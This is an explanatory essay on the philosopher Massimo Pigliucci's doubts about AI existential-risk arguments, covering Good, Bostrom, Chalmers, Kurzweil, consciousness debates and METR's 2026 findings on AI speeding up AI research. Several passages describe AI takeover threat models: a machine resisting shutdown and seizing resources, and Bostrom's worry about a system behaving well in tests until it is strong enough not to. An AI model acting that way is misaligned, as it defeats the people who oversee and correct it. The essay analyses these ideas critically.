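# Massimo Pigliucci's doubts about arguments for existential risk from AI

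## What is the case for existential risk from AI, and where has Pigliucci responded to it?

Massimo Pigliucci is a philosopher of science at the City College of New York. Since 2009 he has criticised the idea that machines will overtake human intelligence and then transform human life or end it. He came to philosophy from biology, and the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2020) in *Prof. Massimo Pigliucci*, credits him with doctorates in genetics, evolutionary biology and philosophy. Much of his popular writing is about pseudoscience. He wrote *Nonsense on Stilts*, a book on how to tell science from bunk, and had a column in *Skeptical Inquirer* from 2002 to 2015. He returned to the magazine in January 2022 with *Science Denialism Is a Form of Pseudoscience*.

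Most of what Pigliucci has written about superhuman machines dates from the middle of his career, when he ran a blog called *Rationally Speaking*. *From the archive*, a 2024 selection from his newsletter *Figs in Winter*, describes his move from evolutionary biology to philosophy of science and then to the Greeks and Romans, who now occupy his academic work and a good part of his private life. Many readers now know him as a Stoic, and his Penguin Random House author page lists the bestseller *How to Be a Stoic* (2017) first among his books.

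### The argument for risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is only part of it: a future in which people live on under machines they can never overrule could count too. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual case for thinking that a superintelligence would be an existential risk goes roughly like this:

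1. Machines may come to match human ability, and then go far beyond it.
2. A very capable system can have almost any goal.
3. Most goals give such a system reasons to gain resources and to keep anyone from stopping it.
4. Humans might then lose control to it for good.

The best-known argument for expecting machines to far exceed human ability was made by the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could. Each new machine would then design a more capable successor, causing a rapid rise in machine intelligence that Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

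Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, based a warning on that proviso in a 2008 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. Suppose that each improvement a system makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of about the same size. The total is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,667 before the process dies out. With *k* at 1.0006, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds it back. Yudkowsky argued that a tiny change in *k* can separate a process that dies out from one that grows explosively, so slow progress up to now is poor evidence of slow progress later. The arithmetic doesn't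 show whether *k* is above or below 1 in real AI research. It also assumes that improvements don't get harder to find, which they may.

The case for existential risk doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though. If machines passed human ability slowly, over fifty years, the worries about goals and control would still apply. People would have more time to notice and correct problems, which is a large difference.

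Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the claims about goals their standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that certain intermediate aims help with a very wide range of final goals, so a capable system will probably adopt them whatever its final goal is. These aims include staying in operation and acquiring matter and energy.

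Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It will make more of them if it has more metal and power, and none if somebody switches it off. Its goal doesn't require it to leave people the metal and power they need. The machine could therefore harm people without hating them or feeling anything at all.

The argument requires only a system that can out-plan the people in charge of it in the areas that matter for staying in charge. Critics tend to describe something more powerful. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay that sorts the public debate into factions, puts the paper-clip machine under "doomsayers" and describes their AI as godlike. An essay on the Just Tech site of the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, calls the superintelligence "quasi-magical".

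The argument is open to doubt where it moves from what AI can do to what it will do. The fact that a machine could have any goal is no evidence about which goals engineers will give it, and a system with a small task and a deadline has little use for vast amounts of metal. The four steps conclude only that catastrophe might happen, and people who take them seriously disagree widely about the odds. At one end is the single-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could drive humanity extinct. At the other end is Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title the computer scientist Scott Aaronson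 (2026) fairly called self-explanatory.

### Kurzweil's Singularity is a different claim

Pigliucci has usually criticized the idea of the Singularity rather than the case for existential risk. "The Singularity" is a loose name for the moment machines surpass humans. It covers both the intelligence explosion and a much more optimistic theory from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Kurzweil, known for his music synthesizers and machines that read printed text, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that technological change is exponential and continues an acceleration already visible in biological evolution. He called this the law of accelerating returns. He predicted that around 2045 change would become so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly, and that people would merge with their machines and live as long as they liked. He divided the history of the universe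 into six epochs, which begin with physics and chemistry, continue through DNA and brains, and end when intelligence has spread so far through matter that the universe "wakes up".

Kurzweil and Bostrom both expect machines to surpass human ability, but Kurzweil's forecast rests on a law of history and comes with a date. The risk case needs neither, because it is about what would follow if somebody built a very capable system with the wrong goal, whenever that happened. Showing that all of Kurzweil's curves are worthless would therefore not refute Bostrom's argument about goals. The two also differ over what the machines would do. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, which would leave little room for the conflict between them that the risk case is about.

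The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, often cites Kurzweil but defends Good's argument. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at human level, "AI+" for intelligence above that level and "AI++" for intelligence far above it, and he argues that each will probably lead to the next. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI++ would endanger people.

### What Pigliucci wrote and said, from 2009 on

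Chalmers drew Pigliucci into the subject with a lecture at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York in November 2009. Pigliucci attended, and attacked the lecture on *Rationally Speaking* the next day. His post responded to the intelligence explosion argument, which goes from AI to AI++, and most of it concerned whether Chalmers had given any reasons for his predictions. Chalmers had also asked how people could keep such machines from driving them to extinction, and Pigliucci answered that people could unplug the machines. That remark, about a sentence long, is probably the most direct thing he has written about loss of control.

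In 2010 Pigliucci debated Yudkowsky, one of the main proponents of the risk case, on Bloggingheads.tv, a website for recorded conversations between two people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later published a transcript. MIRI's *New Transcript* gives the subject as the intelligence explosion in its title, but its text describes a talk about whether a technological singularity is plausible. The two spent much of the conversation on whether a computer could have a mind like a human one, rather than on the risk case.

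In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (11 April 2011), Pigliucci went through the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* almost line by line and concluded that Kurzweil was a crank. He didn't discuss machines with dangerous goals, and had no reason to, since the chapter is hopeful.

Readers noticed the gap at once. Luke, one of the commenters, pointed out that Chalmers defends the intelligence explosion but says little in favor of Kurzweil's kind of Singularity. Another agreed with nearly all of the post but complained that Pigliucci had argued "only against the silliest person in the room". This reader wanted him to address Yudkowsky's version, whose conclusion seemed wrong to the reader even though no single step seemed faulty. Pigliucci said he would look into it further. He defended his choice by saying that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the debate, with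 a recent magazine cover and a documentary on the way. That is a fair reason for a columnist to choose Kurzweil, but it leaves the arguments of less visible people unanswered.

He also told Luke that it was unclear to him how there could be "an intelligence explosion without an accelerating change". He is right that technology would speed up if machines began to design better machines. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require change to have been accelerating beforehand. Good's argument starts from a single machine that is better than people at design, and it would work just as well if that machine arrived after a century of stagnation. It doesn't depend on Kurzweil's claim that change has been speeding up since the origin of life. So the 2011 post is persuasive against Kurzweil's history of the universe, but it doesn't rebut Good or Yudkowsky.

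In the same post and its comments, Pigliucci promised a proper academic critique of Chalmers. *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* followed in 2014 as a chapter in the collection *Intelligence Unbound*. It argues against the idea that a person could survive by having a computer copy and run their mind. Chalmers had discussed that idea too, but it concerns personal identity and consciousness, and someone could reject uploading altogether and still worry about the paper-clip machine.

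There is little on record after that. Danaylov has interviewed Pigliucci twice for his podcast Singularity.FM. The first interview, in May 2020, lasted 80 minutes, and its listed topics include consciousness, mind uploading, the technological singularity and Kurzweil's six epochs, so Kurzweil was still a topic nine years after the blog post. The second was published on 1 December 2022 as *Massimo Pigliucci on Story, Virtue, Character and AI* (Danaylov, 2022). Its topic list is mostly about virtue and role models, and ends with transhumanism (using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind) and AI as technocratic attempts to engineer away human flaws. That criticism is about what people hope to get from AI, and neither list includes loss of control over it.

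Pigliucci's newsletter essay *Some thoughts on Effective Altruism* probably dates from 2023, and it cites a *Guardian* article of 16 November 2022, so it can't be earlier than that. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and some of its members have put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. Pigliucci criticizes the movement's moral philosophy but offers no argument about AI itself. He questions longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and in passing calls Bostrom a "questionable" thinker.

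### Since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before Danaylov posted the second interview. Public argument about extinction from AI grew enormously in the following months, but Pigliucci seems to have stayed out of it. He might have joined in through his columns for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, but the titles that its *Massimo Pigliucci* page lists from December 2023 to November 2024 are about Stoic discipline, Epicurus, Plutarch on listening and similar subjects, and none are about AI.

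Pigliucci appears in Closer To Truth's *What Does Transhumanism Foreshadow?*, a September 2025 podcast episode on AI and the enhancement of the human body. He is one of eight people interviewed in 27 minutes, so each has time for only a remark or two, and the subject is again transhumanism. Closer To Truth has also featured him in a series on the philosophy of transhumanism and AI.

Pigliucci does not seem to have published any change in his views on superintelligence in response to recent AI systems, or any sustained reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His last substantial writing in this area, the uploading chapter, came out in the same year as that book.

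## Are predictions of superintelligence too speculative to test?

In 2009 Pigliucci complained less that Chalmers had reached a false conclusion than that he had given his audience no reason to accept it. Pigliucci was reviewing a talk. Chalmers published the argument the following year, and it is easier to judge in print. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasoned roughly as follows, where a "defeater" is something that stops a predicted step from happening:

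1. Barring defeaters, there will be AI within centuries.
2. Barring defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. Barring defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades more.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive within centuries.

In the paper, Chalmers defines the three labels more exactly: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Pigliucci summarizes the talk as predicting that AI will arrive "soon". Chalmers writes in the paper that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he puts the chance of it by 2100 above one half.

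### The four objections of 2009

Pigliucci understood the argument as projecting the growth of computing power forward into an explosion of intelligence. He wrote that extrapolation is a bad way to predict unless you understand what causes the trend, and that nobody understands what causes intelligence. The rule is sound. If a four-year-old is a meter tall and grows six centimeters a year, extrapolation would make her over three meters tall at forty. We know she won't be, because we know that people stop growing.

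But Chalmers's argument doesn't start from computing power. He wrote that hardware trends were a poor guide, because the main obstacle to AI was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The philosopher Richard Brown made the same point against Pigliucci in *The Singularity, Again*, a post on the Brains blog. Brown had also been at the talk. Pigliucci and several colleagues were sure Chalmers had used the word "extrapolation". Brown couldn't remember whether he had, but could "guarantee that his argument does not depend on it".

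Chalmers relied on two other arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce what the brain does, and the result would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

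To support the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers argued that people can improve most engineering methods once they have them. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, a better algorithm would probably follow soon. He admitted that some methods are exceptions. Human reproduction makes human-level minds, but nobody has found a way to produce geniuses by doing it better. Copying brains has the same limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

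These arguments also answer Pigliucci's charge that Chalmers shifted the burden of proof by simply stating each premise and leaving everyone else to show that it was false. Whatever Chalmers said that evening, the paper gives reasons for every premise, though some are better than others. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may have evolved only through enormous luck, and that a species that had been so lucky would still look back and think it had been easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers conceded that the evolutionary argument should take second place to the one about copying the brain.

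The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Saying that AI++ will come requires strong reasons, but much weaker ones are enough to say that it might come and that a few people should prepare. Chalmers suggested that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. Pigliucci's rule about novel claims is a good rule for deciding what to believe, but people also prepare for events they don't believe will happen, as when they buy fire insurance.

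Pigliucci's complaint that the key terms were undefined has lasted better. The published definitions are clear enough to argue with, and Chalmers stipulated that intelligence should be measured by what a system does, so that nobody had to settle first whether it was conscious. But defining superintelligence by a gap like the one between a person and a mouse doesn't provide a way to measure that gap. Chalmers noted that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. A quantity that grows by 10% at every step rises faster and faster on an ordinary scale but at a steady pace on a logarithmic one.

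Chalmers got around this by dropping the word "intelligence". In the talk he had spoken of an unspecified quantity "G", which Pigliucci mocked. In the paper, G is any ability, possibly programming, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. If G grows, other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, may grow with it. Chalmers acknowledged that whether they would is an open question. According to Brown, Ned Block raised a sharper version of this worry at a later seminar, suggesting that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" with nothing in it that could explode. If so, a machine could become a superb programmer and remain mediocre at everything else.

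Pigliucci's cleverest objection was to the phrase "absent defeaters". When someone asked what counted as a defeater, Chalmers apparently said that it was any obstacle people or nature could create. In that case, Pigliucci wrote, the whole argument amounts to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false.

By the time he published, Chalmers had seen that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything at all that prevented a singularity. His paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. The cause may be circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motives, such as a decision to ban the research. If AI+ systems turned out to be no good at designing AI++, his third premise would be false, and he couldn't save the argument by calling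 that a defeater. The definition therefore answers Pigliucci's objection, except in borderline cases. Chalmers admitted that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the resources to use it is blurry, and a shortage of computer chips could fall on either side.

### Do the gains stay proportional?

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% better than its designer, it can build a machine 10% better than itself. An invented example shows how much depends on this thesis. Ability starts at 1, and each generation of machines builds the next.

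| Gain in each generation | Ability after 25 generations | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 10.8 | grows without limit |
| 10%, then a half of that, a third, a quarter … | 1.45 | grows without limit, but needs over 13 billion generations to reach 10.8 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% … (each half the last) | 1.21 | levels off near 1.21 |

All three start with the same 10% improvement, so an observer who saw only the first generation couldn't tell them apart. The middle row, which is easy to overlook, shows that machines could keep improving themselves forever without ever producing an explosion.

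The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step. It does, but that doesn't show that real machines would achieve such gains. Chalmers agreed that whether they would was the important question. He was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it, and Pigliucci's post didn't either.

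Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He noted that Alan Turing was perhaps not much cleverer than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designed nothing important. This suggests that small differences in ability can have large effects, but it doesn't show that the effects stay as large from one generation to the next, as the third premise requires.

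The same paper of replies contains a good parody, which Chalmers heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. In it, we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers. The superteacher then trains even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Nobody expects one, presumably because a pupil's brain can absorb only so much, however good the teaching is. Chalmers thought machine design might escape this kind of limit, since designers can change the machine. He added that even if gains in quality tailed off, much faster hardware might let a machine do in a second what the Manhattan Project did in years, which would matter nearly as much.

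### Kurzweil's curves and the "Pigliucci paradox"

The charge of careless extrapolation fits Kurzweil much better, because he bases his argument on a curve. In the 2011 post, Pigliucci found that, of six diagrams in Kurzweil's chapter, one showed no data and the other five were strings of "canonical milestones". One of these puts the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art on the same line as the transistor. Kurzweil's sources for the milestones included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a calendar that the astronomer Carl Sagan devised as a metaphor.

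This is a strong criticism, and Pigliucci did not spell out all of it. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of great events will include more from recent times, and history will seem to accelerate whether or not it did. Pigliucci also doubted that anyone could measure "technological change" on a single scale. Anyone can plot the speed of microprocessors, but that measures progress in only one technology.

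Pigliucci also made fun of Kurzweil's forecasting record. In 2005 Kurzweil had predicted that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings, and that images would be written directly onto the retina. One of Kurzweil's defenders replied in the comments that this was largely correct, since people were by then clipping iPods to their shirts, but the forecast wasn't very demanding if an iPod is enough to fulfill it.

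Pigliucci ended with what he thought might be a knockdown argument. The physicist Enrico Fermi had asked why, if intelligent life is common in the galaxy, nobody has seen any of it. Pigliucci asked why, since the Earth isn't special, a Singularity elsewhere hasn't already made the universe "wake up", as Kurzweil expects one to. He called this the "Pigliucci paradox".

Two commenters replied that the usual answers to Fermi's question also apply to the Singularity. Travel between stars may be impossible, or technological societies may not last. Pigliucci agreed that the question has reasonable answers when it is about aliens, but said it has none when it is about the Singularity. He argued that if a Singularity were that easy, it would have happened by now and people would have noticed the universe becoming aware.

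He was right that some of the answers fail against Kurzweil. Civilizations that stay at home would explain an empty sky, but they don't fit a theory on which intelligence is destined to fill the cosmos. The possibility that Shulman and Bostrom raised against Chalmers, that intelligence hardly ever evolves, would answer both puzzles. Suppose that telescopes can reach 10²² planets and that each has one chance in 10²³ of producing a technological species. The expected number of such species is then 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that nobody else is there. Nobody knows the true odds, and they could easily be that low. The Earth would then be special after all, through luck. Also, if a Singularity began a billion light years away half a billion years ago, no sign of it could have reached Earth yet.

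The paradox is inconclusive, but it counts somewhat against the argument for AI risk as well as against Kurzweil, because a machine that always sought more matter and energy would also have a reason to spread. Anyone who resolves the paradox by saying that intelligence almost never evolves has to give up Chalmers's evolutionary argument that producing intelligence can't be very hard.

Later in the thread, Pigliucci gave a fuller answer to the readers who had objected that an intelligence explosion was a different claim from Kurzweil's. After reading an essay by Yudkowsky that separates three schools of thought about the Singularity, he said that all three "seem nuts to me, albeit for slightly different reasons". When asked whether AI would design better AI, and so on, he answered that it might or might not, and that "very likely there are limits". In a later comment he said he saw serious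 reasons to doubt three claims: that a mind can run on any material, that superhuman AI is coming very soon, and that it will lead to a runaway process.

The last of these is the intelligence explosion, so he did reject it. He gave almost no argument beyond the remark about limits, and one annoyed reader asked why that wasn't a prediction too. The best argument on his side of the thread came from a commenter called Alex SL, who gave a concrete reason to expect the gains from self-improvement to shrink. Thinking faster doesn't make experiments run faster, Alex SL wrote, and a self-improving machine would have to build and test a prototype of each successor.

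### Did he say the claim was unfalsifiable?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. It would be natural to sum up Pigliucci's view by saying that predictions of superintelligence aren't falsifiable, especially as he has written so much about telling science from pseudoscience. He doesn't use the word in either post. His own terms are "speculation" and "unsubstantiated", and they mean that a claim lacks evidence, which is a different fault. His joke about "absent defeaters" comes closest to a charge of unfalsifiability, and Chalmers's narrower definition deals with it. (Much later he complained that some claims in effective altruism can't be tested, but that was about judging what donations achieve.)

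Pigliucci made nearly the opposite charge against Kurzweil. He mocked Kurzweil's forecast for 2010 because the year had passed and the forecast had failed, which it could only do if it was testable.

Other writers have made the broader accusations. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes speculation about AI as full of vagueness and complains that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about. That is unfair, since Bostrom's book spends a chapter on possible paths to superintelligence. An essay on the forum LessWrong is titled *The Unfalsifiable Belief in Doomsday Superintelligence*. One reader replied that the essay rested on a misunderstanding of falsifiability, but granted that Bostrom's book would have been more impressive with some bold predictions about the near future. That seems right, because such predictions would have let readers check his judgment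 without waiting for a superintelligence.

The law lecturer John Danaher identifies a more serious difficulty in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He compares Bostrom to religious thinkers who hold that suffering that looks pointless is no evidence against God, because people couldn't expect to see God's reasons. Bostrom warns that a dangerous machine might behave well in every test until it was strong enough not to need to. If so, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of safety, and it is hard to say what would reassure somebody who shares his worry. But this problem is about a machine's goals, and people can still measure whether machines are getting better at building machines.

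A prediction that nobody has tested yet may still be testable. Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries, so no one alive today will see it fail, and nobody could safely test a prediction of human extinction by waiting for the result. The same is true of predictions about nuclear war, but analysts study nuclear risk through its parts, such as false alarms and the reliability of warning systems. The intelligence explosion also has parts that can be studied. If AI systems did not help with AI research, or if each better system sped up the research by less than the one before, that would be evidence against the third premise.

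### What METR measured in 2026

In 2009 and 2011, no AI system contributed enough to AI research for anyone to measure. Some now do, and the most direct attempt so far to measure their contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. The team reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change,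 and tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought the drop might have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but a lot of research doesn't have clear answers. Outsiders also can't check everything, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

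Even so, the finding bears directly on Pigliucci's 2011 reply that AI "may or may not" be able to develop more sophisticated AI. AI is now helping people to do this, probably a good deal, though it has not outdone the best humans at everything. This fits Chalmers's passing remark that self-improvement could in principle begin below the human level, as long as the system was good enough at improving AI.

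The doubling doesn't establish the proportionality thesis, because it is one observation and all three rows of the table begin with a gain. A series of such measurements over several generations of models would distinguish the rows by showing whether the boost from AI grows, holds steady or fades. Alex SL's argument about slow experiments implies that it will fade. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding counts somewhat against the argument for now, but it is little evidence about the years after.

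Measurement may also get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of publicly available models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Companies have still begun to set thresholds for this kind of progress, and outsiders can argue about whether a company has reached one. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

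Pigliucci also said in 2009 that AI had little progress to show after decades of attempts, a claim these results have made out of date. The view was common at the time, and Chalmers partly shared it, writing in the 2010 paper that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Chalmers took the slow progress as a reason for caution about dates, while Pigliucci took it as a sign that human intelligence may not be algorithmic in the way that computer programs are, and so that the whole effort might be misconceived. But Pigliucci was extrapolating from decades of disappointment without knowing what had caused it, which is the kind of inference he had warned Chalmers against.

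## Would a dangerous AI need a mind like ours, and could we not unplug it?

Pigliucci and Yudkowsky met in 2010 to talk about the Singularity, but their debate was mainly about Pigliucci's suspicion that minds don't work the way computer programs do. Yudkowsky opened by separating three meanings of "Singularity", presumably the three from his 2007 essay, which Chalmers lists in a footnote. One is Kurzweil's accelerating change. Another comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought nobody could foresee events after minds smarter than ours arrived, just as nobody can see past a black hole's event horizon. The third is Good's intelligence explosion.

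They soon moved on from all three. By one viewer's summary, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to solve problems across a broad enough range of subjects is intelligent, because that is what the word means. Pigliucci wanted to allow for a system that solved the problems but only simulated intelligence. He then moved from intelligence to consciousness. Human beings, the most intelligent creatures known, have both. Nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness, so nobody can assume that a computer running a copy of a brain would be conscious.

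This move is a problem because the two questions need different evidence. Anyone can test whether a machine solves a wide range of problems by giving it those problems, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. For much of the debate, Pigliucci raised doubts about consciousness and Yudkowsky answered with points about intelligence.

### Simulated sugar and real chess moves

Pigliucci repeatedly compared consciousness to photosynthesis. Biologists understand photosynthesis well, so a programmer could model its chemical reactions on a computer, but he said that "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar". The pseudonymous blogger Disagreeable Me (2013) quotes this from the transcript in *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis*. Making sugar takes particular chemicals, and copying the logical structure of the process isn't enough. Pigliucci suspected that consciousness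 also depends on what a system is made of.

People still use the comparison. A reader commenting on *Does consciousness require more than computation* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, made the same remark about sugar. On the podcast Sean Carroll's Mindscape, the philosopher Ned Block asked whether a simulated rainstorm is wet and whether consciousness is like that.

Yudkowsky replied that thinking is more like arithmetic. If a computer simulates an adding machine and gets 12 from 7 and 5, it has really added them. This begs the question about consciousness, since he and Pigliucci disagreed about whether consciousness is more like a sum or more like sugar. But it is hard to resist as a reply about intelligence. Suppose a computer simulates a grandmaster's brain, the simulated grandmaster decides on a rook move, and somebody makes that move on a wooden board. If the move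 gives check, the opponent has to deal with it, even though the grandmaster was only a simulation.

The blogger Disagreeable Me argued that the only thing a brain has to produce reliably is information, which is the same in any medium, as a novel is the same in paperback or as an audiobook. By the blogger's account, Pigliucci was astonished and took this to mean that brains produce no chemicals, which they obviously do. But a weaker claim is enough for the risk argument. The blogger told a doubtful commenter that the brain's job is to control the body through signals, and a computer can send signals too. A reader of Pigliucci's 2009 post on Rationally Speaking, ppnl, pointed out that although a model of a tornado can't destroy a house, a model of a brain that controlled a body should be able to walk and talk.

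The sugar comparison is relevant to risk because a computer can produce the recipe for a poison but not the poison itself. To do physical harm, an AI system would need equipment it could control or people willing to help it. A forecast that assumes the harm will happen once the system works out how to cause it leaves out the step of getting that equipment or help, which may be slow and easy to notice. This step is much shorter for harm done through software, bank transfers or persuasion, since all of these consist of information.

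### The uploading chapter

In *Mind uploading*, Pigliucci (2014) repeated the point about simulation and added other arguments against Chalmers's view that a computer copy of a brain could be conscious. John Danaher reviewed the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and found some of its arguments much better than others. He was least impressed by an appeal to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor helped found the computational theory of mind, which holds that mental processes, perhaps including consciousness, are computations, but he later decided that this was true of only some of them. Danaher complained that Pigliucci gave Fodor's conclusion without the reasons for it and didn't mention the psychologist Steven Pinker's reply.

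Another argument concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly the claim that a Turing machine, a very simple idealized computer, can do any calculation a person could do by mechanically following rules. Some philosophers have taken it to mean that a Turing machine can do whatever any machine can do. Pigliucci, following the Turing scholar Jack Copeland, objected that this is a much stronger claim. If the stronger claim is false, the brain could be a machine and still do something that no computer can.

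He was right about the logic, but the argument establishes only a possibility. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. This would count against the computational theory of mind if people could do it, but there is no sign that they can. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* noted that nobody has found a problem that human brains can solve but computers provably cannot. Danaher had a different complaint, that a computational theory of mind needn't be about ordinary digital computers.

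Danaher was more sympathetic to Pigliucci's argument about materials. Pigliucci compared minds with life. Life on Earth uses carbon, and silicon is the only other element that could form molecules of similar complexity. Neurons have to grow, form connections and respond to chemical signals, so most materials won't do. Pigliucci said that whether silicon neurons could work as well as carbon ones was a question for experiment: "They might or might not, we do not know."

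Pigliucci did not claim that machine minds are impossible in principle. He thought minds are entirely physical, and his 2009 post attributes intelligence and consciousness to the activity of a physical brain. When some readers accused him of vitalism, the discredited belief that living things run on a special force, he added a postscript calling the charge "baloney". He had meant only that brains are not directly analogous to computers.

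Danaher agreed that nobody knows which features of a brain an artificial copy would have to keep. A copy that kept everything would be another biological brain, and a simpler one might lack something essential. Engineers can build an artificial heart, he said, because they can observe from outside everything they need to know about what a heart does, which isn't true of consciousness.

That contrast supports Pigliucci's caution about uploading, but it also shows why the same caution does little to weaken the case for AI risk. The abilities that would make an AI dangerous can be observed, as the heart's can. Engineers can see whether a system writes working code or persuades people without knowing whether it feels anything.

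The dispute about materials has continued. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* takes a position close to Pigliucci's, arguing that thinking uses energy and that how much it needs depends on the material. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues the opposite, on the ground that the universe probably contains at least a thousand species with sophisticated behavior, built from substantially different materials, and it would be odd if only the ones like us were conscious. This may well be right, but a conscious alien with unfamiliar chemistry would still be a living thing, and its existence wouldn't show that a computer chip can be conscious.

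### Which doubts bear on the danger?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, separates two views about why computers might not be conscious. One is that ordinary computers could never match the behavior of a conscious animal such as a frog, and the other is that they might match it but still have no experiences. Only the first view gives us a reason to worry less about risk. A machine that could out-plan people would be about as dangerous with feelings as without them, unless those feelings included sympathy.

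It is hard to tell which view Pigliucci held. Richard, a commenter on Disagreeable Me's post, had read Pigliucci's side of the debate and thought he first denied that a computer could behave like a human brain, then seemed to accept it. Richard added that a computer that can behave that way can do what human brains do, including building AI. Disagreeable Me's impression was that Pigliucci was agnostic about whether a computer could behave that way and mainly interested in consciousness, and so had little to say about the Singularity.

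That is a little unfair to the 2009 post, which does express doubts about what machines could do. In the comments on Rationally Speaking, Pigliucci argued that if computing power were the same as intelligence, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would be vastly more intelligent than Kasparov, when in fact it was only better at chess. A reader objected that it probably wasn't even better at chess, since it had lost an earlier match and won the second after Kasparov took unusual risks. Pigliucci accepted the correction but said his point stood.

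Pigliucci's point stood, but Yudkowsky could have agreed with it, because he also thought intelligence required breadth. Pigliucci's further conclusion was weaker. He reasoned that computers already had far more power and speed than brains and still weren't intelligent, so they must lack something other than power. ppnl denied the premise. A good desktop processor of the time had about 730 million transistors, while a brain has about a hundred billion neurons, and imitating one neuron would probably take many transistors. If computers were far less powerful than brains, their lack of intelligence in 2009 was no evidence about what more power would do.

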